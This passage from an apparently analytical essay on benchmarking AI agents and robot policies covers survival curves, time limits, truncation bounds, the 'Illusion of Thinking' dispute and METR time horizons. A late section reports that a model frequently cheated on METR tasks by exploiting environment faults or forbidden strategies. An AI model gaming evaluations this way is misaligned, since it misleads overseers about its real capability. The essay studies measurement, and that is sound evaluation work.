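Arkhangelskiy calculated several summaries from the same curves:

| Policy | Placed within 30 s | Restricted mean time (240 s limit) | Human-relative throughput | Chance of beating the human's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 51% | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| OpenPI | 47% | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| ACT | 44% | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 13.4% |
| SmolVLA | Not reported | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 2.7% |

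Human-relative throughput is the human's restricted mean time divided by the policy's, calculated for each of the four types of object and then averaged. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen placement by the policy takes less time than a randomly chosen one by the human.

GR00T leads in the first two columns, OpenPI in the third and ACT in the fourth. ACT ranks third in the other columns but first in the fourth because its curve crosses those of OpenPI and GR00T. ACT makes more very fast placements than either, but also more slow or failed ones. The human took about 10 seconds per placement, so only very fast placements affect the fourth column.

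ACT's lead there reflects the choice of human reference more than any difference from the other policies. When Arkhangelskiy compared the policies directly, ACT was faster than OpenPI 51% of the time and faster than GR00T 50% of the time, which is no detectable advantage. OpenPI and GR00T also switch places in the ranking when the difference between them is well within the margin of error. A buyer should therefore conclude that OpenPI and GR00T are about equally good and that ACT's value depends on whether the job benefits from occasional speed.

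### What the tests could separate

To test whether two policies differ, Arkhangelskiy used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between their curves. The test averages this distance over the four types of object. A second test, the log-rank test, compares each policy's successes over time with the number expected if both policies had the same curve.

SmolVLA differed significantly from every other policy in the log-rank test (p below 10⁻¹⁴ after correction for six comparisons), as did GR00T from ACT (p = 0.001) and OpenPI from ACT (p = 0.004). OpenPI and GR00T did not differ significantly in either the log-rank test (uncorrected p = 0.54) or the KS test (uncorrected p = 0.12).

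Arkhangelskiy also drew smaller samples from the data to see how many episodes each method needs. The table shows how many episodes per policy and object it took to detect a difference in at least 80% of samples:

| Pair | Success rate at 30 or 60 s | KS distance |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA and any other policy | 5 | 5 to 10 |
| GR00T and ACT | More than 30 | 25 |
| OpenPI and ACT | More than 30 | 30 |
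| OpenPI and GR00T | More than 30 | More than 30 (about 45 predicted) |

Using the whole curve clearly helped distinguish policies that were close together. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because resampling treats every chance difference in the original data as real. With 30 episodes per object, the KS test detected a significant difference between OpenPI and GR00T in 63% of samples, but not in the full data.

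The KS distance doesn't show which policy is better. Arkhangelskiy constructed three curves for which, comparing each pair at its widest gap, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Deciding which policy is better requires a summary such as the restricted mean time, so evaluators again have to choose between summaries.

These sample sizes are large for the field. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on similar robot policies from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 40% to 89%. With 14 successes in 20 trials, it runs from 48% to 86%.

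The paper also claims that the KS test needs about 30 times fewer episodes than a test of success rates, which is too generous. The figure rests on a formula for the number of paired trials needed to detect a difference Δ in success rates:

N ≈ (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − Δ²))² / Δ²,

where p is the share of pairs in which only one of the two policies succeeds. Arkhangelskiy sets Δ to 5 percentage points and p to between 10% and 25%, and reports 600 to 1,500 pairs. The formula actually gives about 310 to 780. The comparison is also uneven, because the KS distances between the three closest pairs were 12 to 18 points. For a difference of 15 points and p = 25%, the formula gives 85 pairs, against the 25 to 45 episodes that the KS test needs. Part of the remaining advantage comes from PhAIL's design, since each episode supplies about 4.4 placements and the formula assumes a single result per trial.

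*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also reduces the number of trials, but by checking the evidence as results come in and stopping once the comparison is clear. It accepts more detailed scores than success or failure.

### The gap below 100%

A time-to-success curve usually levels off below 100%. Arkhangelskiy says in several places that the remaining gap equals the rate of hard failures, meaning drops and safety stops, but elsewhere correctly notes that it also includes timeouts. In the example with ten attempts, the gap at 60 seconds is 70%, because 20% of the attempts had ended in a drop and 50% were still running.

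The mix-up affects one of the benchmark's main measures. When PhAIL launched, Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that it would rate robots by units per hour and mean time between failures instead of success rates. The paper calculates the mean time between failures (or human assists) as

RMST(τ) / (1 − F(τ)),

which counts every unfinished attempt as a failure. For the ten attempts, this gives 49/0.7 = 70 seconds. But the arm worked for 415 seconds in total and dropped two objects, which is one drop every 208 seconds.

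Units per hour has a similar problem. The paper defines it as 3,600 divided by the mean time of successful attempts, which gives 154 for this arm, but the arm actually placed three objects in 415 seconds, or 26 per hour. The paper also treats units per hour as proportional to 1/RMST, which is wrong because only RMST includes time spent on unsuccessful attempts.

Both measures also depend on the time limit. Cutting the limit from 60 seconds to 30 would reduce the arm's restricted mean time from 49 seconds to 27, and its mean time between failures from 70 seconds to 34. A longer limit therefore makes the same arm look slower but more reliable. Arkhangelskiy found this trade-off in PhAIL's data for limits between 30 and 240 seconds, and warns that the choice of limit can change the ranking.

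### When censoring at a limit is harmless

If every attempt starts from zero and has the same limit, chosen in advance, the curve up to that limit can be drawn by counting, without any assumption about the censored attempts. It can't show what would have happened after the limit.

This changes if someone stops attempts because they are going badly. If an operator had stopped the five slow attempts after 25 seconds, only two would have remained in the count. The drop at 30 seconds and the success at 40 would then each have represented 35% of all attempts, and the estimated success rate would have risen from 30% to 55% with no additional successes. PhAIL largely avoids this because the operator could intervene only for safety, and those stops count as failures.

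PhAIL has a less obvious problem because it restarts the clock after each placement. *The refinement of repeated exact time-to-event modeling* (2026) describes this as a widely used way to apply the Kaplan-Meier method to repeated events. But the time limit applies to the whole episode, so a slow first placement leaves less time for the second. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Semiparametric Trend Analysis for Stratified Recurrent Gap Times Under Weak Comparability Constraint* that every interval after the first is therefore subject to "induced censoring", even if the overall limit is fixed.

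For example, suppose two episodes have six items each and a limit of 60 seconds. In the first, every placement takes 10 seconds, and the arm finishes all six. In the second, every placement takes 40 seconds, so the arm finishes one and runs out of time 20 seconds into the next. Without the limit, half of the twelve placements would take 10 seconds. But the data contain only eight attempts, six of which took 10 seconds, so the estimated F(10) is 75%.

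This bias could affect PhAIL's data, because placement times within an episode were strongly correlated (0.66 to 0.71). Arkhangelskiy resampled whole episodes when calculating confidence intervals, which accounts for the correlation in the width of the intervals but doesn't correct the bias in the curve itself. Repeating the analysis with only the first placement of each episode would show how much the bias matters.

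Unequal censoring also makes it harder to handle drops. A drop recorded as T = ∞ never leaves the Kaplan-Meier count, while attempts that run out of time do. Suppose two of ten attempts end in a drop after 5 seconds, four are cut off after 20 seconds and four succeed after 30 seconds. The two drops are still in the count at 30 seconds, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate of success is 4/6, or 67%. The cumulative incidence function gives 80%, which is right if the four interrupted attempts would have gone like the four that continued. The two methods agree when every attempt has the same time limit. PhAIL uses Kaplan-Meier with T = ∞ for drops. Few of its attempts ended in drops, so the error is probably small early on, but it could grow towards the end of the curve, where few other attempts remain.

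### Failures that look the same on the curve

Drops and safety stops affect F(t) in the same way, because both count as attempts that never succeed. ACT had the highest drop rate of the four policies and few or no safety stops, while SmolVLA had an average drop rate and by far the most safety stops. A warehouse could perhaps put a tray under ACT's workspace to catch what it drops, but it would need someone standing by to stop SmolVLA. Two policies that need such different precautions could have identical success curves, and no test based on those curves could distinguish them, however many episodes it used.

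Separate cumulative incidence curves for drops and safety stops would show the difference, and whether the failures come early or late. PhAIL publishes the video and event records of each episode, so other researchers could draw these curves. The curves would still leave out any violation that doesn't end an attempt.

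## Would the unfinished runs have succeeded with more time?

The two invented agents, A and B, both succeed 70% of the time. If all their timeouts became successes, their success rates could rise to at most 72% for A and 95% for B.

These ceilings come from counting. Suppose that S of N episodes succeed and that the limit stops another T before they succeed. If the evaluator had let every episode continue, the S successes would still be successes, and a dropped cup would still be on the floor. Only the T unfinished episodes could change. The number of successes under the longer limit, S′, therefore satisfies

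S ≤ S′ ≤ S + T.

The bound holds however hard the unfinished episodes were. But its width is the truncation rate, T/N, so running more episodes doesn't narrow it.

The upper end may also be unreachable in practice. A SAT solver searches for a way to make a logical formula true or proves that none exists. Standard solvers always finish eventually, so with unlimited time every timeout would become a success. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) chose 100 formulas for a test with a 30-minute limit. One standard solver left 34% of them unsolved after 24 hours.

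The lower end of the range depends on how the evaluator records success. If an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, more time can't reduce the number of successes, S. Many coding tests instead check whatever files exist when the run stops, so a run can pass while the agent is still working. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.8% of the graded timed-out runs had passed. With more time, some of those agents might have broken their own work. If P of the successes come from runs that were still going at the limit, the lower end is S − P. An evaluation with 500 successes, 12 of them from timed-out runs, and 88 unsuccessful timeouts has a range of 488 to 588.

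### Agents that plan around the limit

The bound assumes that extending the time limit wouldn't change what happens before the old limit. This assumption is reasonable if the agent doesn't know the limit and the harness doesn't act on it. The assumption fails for an agent that adjusts its behavior to the time remaining, such as the car in the slow queue that overtakes only when time is short.

Suppose agent A can observe the time remaining, and 100 of its 250 irreversible failures happen because it hurries. A longer limit could then raise its success rate to 82%, ten percentage points above the supposed ceiling. A longer limit can also lower the success rate below S. For example, a language model might repair a program with a small fix when it has one hour, but rewrite the whole module and break it when it has eight.

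A harness can cause the same problem. Terminus-2, the standard harness for Terminal-Bench, starts summarizing the conversation when fewer than 8,000 tokens of the context window remain free. A larger window postpones the summary, so the run changes before it reaches the old limit.

Training under limits can also change how an agent uses its turns. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to repair scientific software, with limits on the number of turns and the length of its responses. In one training run, attempts that hit a limit counted as failures, and the model learned to write less than a third as many tokens per turn. As a result, more attempts ran out of turns, and the average reward fell below its starting point. An evaluator who lifted the limits afterward would still be testing a model that had learned to take short turns. The bound would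 hold for that model, but it wouldn't show what the model could have learned under looser limits.

### A bound that leaves the question open

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used this kind of bound in *ToolBottleneckBench* to study whether a long list of tools confuses language models. They tested 21 configurations, each pairing a model with a provider, on invented office tasks such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. The harness listed either 8 or 128 tools, always including the ones the task required. A model could write at most 1,024 tokens per response, and with many providers this limit also counted reasoning tokens. A response that hit the limit ended the episode.

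Each list length had 3,024 matched episodes. The longer list lowered the success rate by 12.3 percentage points, but it also raised the share of episodes that ended at the cap from 1.6% to 13.6%. The models might have chosen badly from the longer list, or they might only have needed a higher cap to finish reasoning about it.

A comparison has two sets of unfinished episodes, and the uncertainty from each adds up. If every truncated episode with 128 tools had succeeded and every one with 8 tools had failed, the effect would be −12.3 + 13.6 = +1.3 points. In the opposite case, it would be −12.3 − 1.6 = −13.9 points. The range for the difference is therefore as wide as the sum of the two truncation rates, and here it includes zero. Xu and colleagues could narrow it to between −12.3 and −0.3 points only by assuming that truncated episodes would have turned out the same way with both lists.

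Other evidence suggested that the cap caused the drop. In the 2,595 pairs where neither episode hit the cap, success was only 1.5 points lower with the longer list. In the eight configurations that never hit the cap with the longer list, success changed by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. But excluding truncated episodes may exclude the harder ones, and the models that never hit the cap may just be better models. Xu and colleagues needed to change the cap itself to test its effect.

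### Raising the cap

They ran eight of the configurations again with caps of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. The table shows how many points the longer list added to or took from the success rate:

| Configurations | Cap of 1,024 | Cap of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Six that often hit the cap | −43.7 | −2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, which sometimes did | −2.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna, which never did | −3.1 | −2.1 |

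The lower token cap truncated between 31% and 70% of the 128-tool episodes in each of the six configurations in the first row. The higher cap truncated no more than 1.4% in any of them. Most of their apparent difficulty with long tool lists therefore came from running out of tokens, though long lists still reduced performance slightly.

An earlier experiment with a cap of 4,096 tokens didn't remove the truncation whose effect it was meant to measure. Two configurations that had often hit the original cap still hit the higher one in 20% to 25% of their 128-tool episodes, above the 5% ceiling Xu and colleagues had set for this check. Their penalty barely changed, from 23.6 to 21.3 points, which would have suggested the opposite, that raising the cap makes little difference. When a higher limit brings no improvement, the first thing to check is how many runs hit the new limit.

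The cap doesn't explain every loss. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points with the longer list, although it hit the cap in only 0.7% of those episodes.

Rerunning episodes also introduces chance. Even with the same cap of 1,024 tokens, two repeats of the sweep gave different outcomes in 17.5% of cases. An evaluator who reruns only the failed episodes with a higher limit will therefore see some successes that the higher limit did not cause. In a smaller pilot by Xu and colleagues, 27 of 65 failed episodes succeeded when rerun with four times the cap, but 16 of the 65 succeeded when rerun with no change.

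In the saved responses from the nine configurations that reported reasoning tokens separately, 171 first responses to the 128-tool list hit the token cap. In 120 of these, the model had produced only reasoning and had not yet called a tool or written any visible text. Most came from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The automatic grader recorded such episodes as failures to select the right tool because that was the first requirement they hadn't met. The model made no call in any of the 849 failures with this label, and 838 of them had hit the cap. A developer who relied on the labels would have tried to improve tool choice.

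Across the benchmark, 91.5% of the 3,725 failures ended at a limit set by the harness, and only 5.5% ended in a wrong conclusion. Raising these limits might not turn all of the 91.5% into successes, because in some of those episodes the agent wasted too many calls to finish within its limit and might have wasted any extra calls too.

### Giving coding agents up to 32 times as long

Buchanan and colleagues ran the same kind of test with clock time. They had repaired 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to make Terminal-Bench 2.1. Under the standard time limits, more than half of the failed trials on 2.1 were timeouts. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. These shares exclude trials that ended in infrastructure errors, about 27% of the total. The harnesses ran different models, so the range doesn't show that Claude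 Code itself is slow.

The researchers then gave some of the agents up to 32 times the standard limit. An agent could stop as soon as it finished.

The clearest change was in the comparison between harnesses. With the standard limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2. The extended limit closed that gap and reduced the gap for GPT 5.4 mini from about 30 points to 5. The models could solve nearly as many tasks in Terminus-2, but they took longer. A company that needs answers within the standard limit still has good reason to choose Codex, but most of the original gap is not evidence that Codex makes the models more capable.

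The weaker models, Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, solved more tasks as the time limit rose, but levelled off below the stronger models. This comparison used coverage, the estimated chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which is more lenient than an ordinary success rate. Some runs of the small Qwen models still timed out at the longest limit, 32 times the standard one, so those models might have solved more tasks with even more time. Most of the other agents had almost no timeouts left but still failed some tasks, which more time alone would probably not have solved.

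The results also depended on the benchmark version. GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 than on 2.0 and overtook GPT 5.4, whose coverage barely changed. An agent will still fail with more time if the test rejects its correct answer.

Repeating every task at 32 times the limit takes a lot of compute, so Buchanan and colleagues used a less demanding rule when they repaired the benchmark. If a task's known correct solution barely fitted within its limits, they generally raised the limits to at least one and a half times what the solution and its checks needed. This protects against limits that make a task impossible, but an agent may still run out of time because finding a solution usually takes much longer than running it.

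### How much room three other benchmarks leave

Three other benchmarks from 2026 have no such sweep, but they report how often runs hit the limit and what those runs had achieved. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long computer tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment, and gave credit for completed parts. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is built from the work of professionals in 55 fields. ScienceIDE's public test has 85 tasks in which an agent must repair or complete scientific software.

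| Benchmark | Limit | How often runs hit it | What those runs had achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 90 minutes | 79% of unresolved runs | 10% to 35% of the credit on average, depending on the model |
| Agents' Last Exam | 5 hours | 3.8% of all runs | 20.7 points out of 100 on average, against 33.2 for other runs |
| ScienceIDE | 1 hour | 0% to 37.3% of attempts, depending on the model | Counted as failures |

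In Agents' Last Exam, the overall pass rate would have risen by less than four points even if every run that hit the time limit had gone on to pass. On the hardest tier of tasks, where the average pass rate is below 1%, 6.4% of runs hit the limit, so more time could have added at most 6.4 points. Nearly all the failures on that tier have another cause. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, excluding timeouts because they reflect the environment rather than the agent's reasoning. Of the remaining failures, the agent chose a wrong strategy in 30%, lacked knowledge of the field in 25%, and stopped early or didn't deliver everything the task required in 17%, often with time to spare.

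The runs that hit the limit scored lower within every tier, so the mix of easy and hard tiers doesn't explain the whole difference:

| Tier | Average score, runs that ended earlier | Average score, runs that hit the limit | Share of runs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 48.6 | 39.2 | 3.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 25.9 | 17.7 | 3.2% |
| Last-Exam | 7.0 | 1.3 | 6.4% |

In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the bound is too wide to be informative. Of the 782 runs, 732 were unresolved, but Li and colleagues classified only 660 of these. The missing 72 match the number left unresolved by Grok 4.5 and one of the two GPT models that tied for second place, so the breakdown probably omits those two models. The other 15 models would then have 690 runs, with 30 successes and 518 timeouts. Their success rate with unlimited time could be anything from 4% to 79%.

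Partial credit makes the top of that range look unlikely. An agent that has earned a third of the credit after 90 minutes would need another three hours at the same pace, and most had earned less. But credit rarely builds up evenly. An agent can spend an hour understanding a broken program and then fix several parts of it in ten minutes. Li and colleagues conclude that time efficiency limits current agents. This fits the data, but only a run with a longer limit could show how much of the shortfall time efficiency explains.

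The high timeout rate is also partly a result of how the tasks were chosen. The benchmark's designers repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro for 90 minutes and adjusted the tasks until they were difficult but still solvable in principle. Runs on tasks selected this way will tend to reach a 90-minute limit. The limit may not have been uniform, since runs by the model Hy3 lasted 176 minutes on average.

More time would not have helped the 124 runs in which the agent stopped by itself. Some agents gave up early, such as Kimi K2.6, which had earned 11% of the credit on average when it stopped. Others wrongly believed that they had finished. In 14 runs the agent had at least 75% of the credit, and on one set of legal tasks seven models stopped with 80% to 87% of the credit and about 20 minutes left. These agents needed to check their work and already had time to do so.

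ScienceIDE shows the same contrast between models that rarely succeed. Its Qwen model reached the one-hour limit in 37.3% of its attempts, and its unsuccessful attempts lasted 48.5 minutes on average. Claude Haiku never reached the limit. Its unsuccessful attempts lasted 7.7 minutes on average, and in 74.9% of all attempts it returned code no better than the broken version it had received. A longer limit might help Qwen a lot, but Haiku's bound is the same as its measured success rate.

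Haiku could also use spare time to start the task again. Among the models with complete data, 28.0% of model-task combinations had both a success and a failure within the first three attempts. About seven of Haiku's typical failed attempts would fit into an hour. Restarting would help only if the agent could tell which attempt had worked, and ScienceIDE hides its final checks from the agent.

Success over the course of the hour also shows which models were still gaining when time ran out:

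| Model | Points gained between 20 and 60 minutes | Success rate at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 2.0 | 63.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | 11.8 | 67.1% |
| Opus 5 | 16.0 | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 30.2 | Below 40% |

After ten minutes, Astra led Fable by 49.6% to 25.9%, and Fable overtook it only after about 31 minutes. Extending the runs beyond an hour would probably help Astra little and Qwen more. Geng and colleagues caution that they took the figures for earlier times from one-hour runs and did not repeat the test with shorter limits. An agent that knew it had ten minutes might have worked differently, so the bound's assumption that the time limit doesn't change how an agent works matters for shorter limits as well as longer ones.

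### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a disagreement about truncation became a public argument over whether language models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models on four puzzles whose size can be increased gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small puzzles reliably, but beyond a certain size their success rate dropped to zero. As they approached that size, they also used fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. The paper concluded that the models' ability to reason breaks down as problems become more complex.

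Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the larger towers need more moves than a model has room to write, and that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, have no solution.

The first objection can be checked with arithmetic. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models could write about 64,000 tokens, and a move takes perhaps ten:

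| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 330,000 |

On these assumptions, no model could have written out a solution for 13 disks or more, so failures on those puzzles are not evidence of poor reasoning. But the success rate had already collapsed by about ten disks, where the full list of moves would have fitted within the output limit several times over.

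The Apple researchers answered that the first wrong move came long before any limit. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first error around move 100 of 1,023. Under their rules an illegal move can't be undone, so such an attempt has failed even if the model later runs out of tokens. Checking for earlier errors is a good way to tighten the bound, because it removes from T every episode that failed before the limit. An evaluator can do this wherever a program can check each step.

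The position of the first error is weaker evidence of why the model failed. A model may have learned the method but occasionally make a mistake carrying it out. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves in 73% of attempts, 255 moves in 8% and 1,023 moves almost never. Its first error will come after about 100 moves on average. Its success rate falls sharply as the puzzle grows, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. With 99.9% accuracy, it would complete 1,023 moves in 36% of attempts.

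The length limit may contribute even to errors that occur early in a run. Lawsen pointed to answers in which the model wrote that it would stop listing moves to keep the response from getting too long. A model that predicts its answer will be too long might also skip some checking and make an early error. Testing this would require changing the limit, or what the model is told about it, and seeing whether the first error occurs at a different point.

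Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they did well in fewer than 5,000 tokens. This suggests that they knew the method, which is widely published, but it doesn't show that they could carry out thousands of moves themselves, which is what the Apple researchers tested.

The objection to River Crossing was correct. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. When the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so any model must score zero. Those episodes should be counted as faults in the test rather than failures of the model. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. It went wrong after about four moves, so neither an output limit nor an impossible puzzle explains that failure.

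Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found that each side had been partly right. For the Tower of Hanoi, they let the models solve the puzzle in stages, so that no single answer had to contain the full list of moves. The models still began to fail at around eight disks, so the output limit couldn't have been the only cause. For River Crossing, they used only solvable versions, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

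Later work separates the possible causes more clearly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 a little over 400. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported that their system had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave a small model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. No answer came near an output limit, and voting stopped slips from accumulating. Systems built on language models can therefore get past the collapse at ten disks, although this result doesn't show what one model can do alone in a single answer.

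ToolBottleneckBench reports a similar collapse among models from 2026. In one experiment, the agent had to follow a chain of records, each of which pointed to the next. The success rate was 91.2% when the task required 2 tool calls, 87.5% with 6, 85.0% with 14 and 0.0% with 30. In the 30-call task, 69 of the 80 episodes exceeded the budget of 128,000 tokens and no agent got beyond 23 calls, so the 0.0% may not mean that the models can't follow long chains.

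In a related test with 30-call tasks, Xu and colleagues let a simple program follow the chain and left the model to do the rest. The success rate rose from 0% to 96.6%, and the average episode used about 21,000 tokens instead of 130,000. The tasks were therefore solvable within the budget, but the program did most of the work. Xu and colleagues did not rerun the 80 episodes with a larger token budget, so the models' success rate with only that change could have been anything from 0% to 86%.

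## What happens when the outcomes are folded back into one number?

Someone who has to choose between agents needs a way to weigh their outcomes against each other. A leaderboard has to rank its entrants, and a warehouse buying one robot arm may find that no arm has both the most successes and the fewest breakages. Any single number used to make the choice gives every outcome a weight, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately.

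The success rate counts all unsuccessful episodes the same, whether a robot arm smashed a vase or was still reaching for it when time ran out. The rate of safe successes counts a success with a violation as a failure, and the restricted mean time assigns the full time limit to every attempt that doesn't succeed.

### When the less successful agent is the better choice

Consider two more invented agents, C and D:

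| Ending | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 75% | 70% |
| Irreversible failure | 22% | 5% |
| Timeout | 3% | 25% |

Suppose a success costs nothing, a timeout costs 1 and an irreversible failure costs k. The cost of 100 episodes is then 22k + 3 for C and 5k + 25 for D. D is cheaper when

22k + 3 > 5k + 25, or k > 22/17 ≈ 1.3.

C has 17 more irreversible failures than D, and D has 22 more timeouts than C, so their weighted totals are equal when the weight k on an irreversible failure is 22/17, or about 1.3. At k = 1, C wins with a total of 25 to D's 30, as it does on success rate. D wins at k = 2, with 35 to C's 47, and at k = 10, with 75 to C's 223.

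A buyer can often use the break-even weight without knowing the exact value of k. If a worker needs two minutes to reset the arm after a timeout, D is the better choice when an irreversible failure takes more than about two minutes and 35 seconds of work to deal with. Sweeping up broken glass takes longer than that, so D is better whether k is 5 or 50.

The rewards used in training also weight these outcomes. The Munich robot in *TASC* lost as many points for a collision as for a timeout, so k was 1. In Van Der Meer and colleagues' rewards, a timeout was 1 point worse than a success and hitting a person was 1.5 points worse, so k was 1.5. If C's and D's irreversible failures were collisions with people, C would score higher with the Munich weights and D with Van Der Meer and colleagues' weights. This comparison ignores discounting and the smaller rewards given during an episode.

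The same arithmetic can rank the two policies that Van Der Meer and colleagues found nearly tied on success. DIR-SAFE's collision rate was 5.1 percentage points higher than MPPI's, and its timeout rate was 5.3 points lower. MPPI is better if a collision is more than 1.04 times as bad as a timeout, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is.

Prices work less well when one event is much worse than the rest. An operator might lose its license after a single serious injury, so a second injury wouldn't cost the same as the first. In that case it may be better to set a maximum rate for the event and compare only the agents that stay below it. A limit of 10% on irreversible failures would rule out agent C whatever its success rate.

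### Three scores for the same model

How an evaluator treats one type of outcome can change a score far more when the score comes from a curve fitted to the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, summarizes a language model's ability with a "50% time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, which is typically several times shorter than a person's on the tasks it completes.

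METR lets each model attempt about 230 tasks several times each and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. In a March analysis of the method, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to these scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance that the model passes a task that takes a human t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. If β is 1, p is h/(h + t), so a model with a ten-hour horizon would pass 91% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at ten-hour tasks and 20% at 40-hour tasks. The fitting program looks for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

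The curve has no place for a third outcome, and in June 2026 that became a problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

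| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos on the first figure. On the third figure, it would be far ahead of both.

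Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model completes tasks within the rules. This is probably closest to what a customer cares about, since a program that only appears to pass its tests is of little use, but it may understate how well the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing mark by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts estimates how well the model would do if it never cheated, but only if those attempts would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest. If the model tends to cheat when it can't find an honest solution, most of the discarded attempts would have been failures, and the estimate will be too high.

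### Why discarding attempts made the estimate worse

Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its long tasks. These were among the most informative, because the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%, and tasks that a model nearly always passes show only that the horizon is further out.

A small invented example shows the effect. A model attempts three tasks ten times each. It passes the one-hour task nine times and the four-hour task seven times, and it cheats in all ten attempts at a 16-hour task. With β fixed at 1, the best-fitting horizon is the one for which the expected number of passes equals the observed number:

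| Treatment of the ten cheating attempts | Passes | Horizon | Horizon with two more honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 16 of 30 | 4.8 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Discard | 16 of 20 | 9.2 hours | 22 hours |
| Count as successes | 26 of 30 | 40 hours | 92 hours |

The longest task left after discarding takes four hours, but the estimated horizon is 9.2 hours. So the curve has to be extrapolated beyond the data, and one more pass on each short task more than doubles the estimate. METR's program also has to estimate β, which adds uncertainty.

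METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. None of its tasks took a human more than 30 hours, and it regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks, which rules out the 71-hour and 270-hour figures. The 11.3-hour figure is below that limit, but its confidence interval extends well above it. The figure also depends on how many cheating attempts METR detected, since any it missed count as successes. METR adds that its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats.

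METR therefore relied instead on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### A better record can lower the score

Time horizons also depend on choices unrelated to cheating. In the March analysis, METR altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five, nearly doubled to over two hours. Someone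 who followed only the 50% horizon would have concluded that the model had become worse.

The time horizon also depends on which tasks are included. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes if METR leaves out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and researchers often had to guess how long those would take a human.

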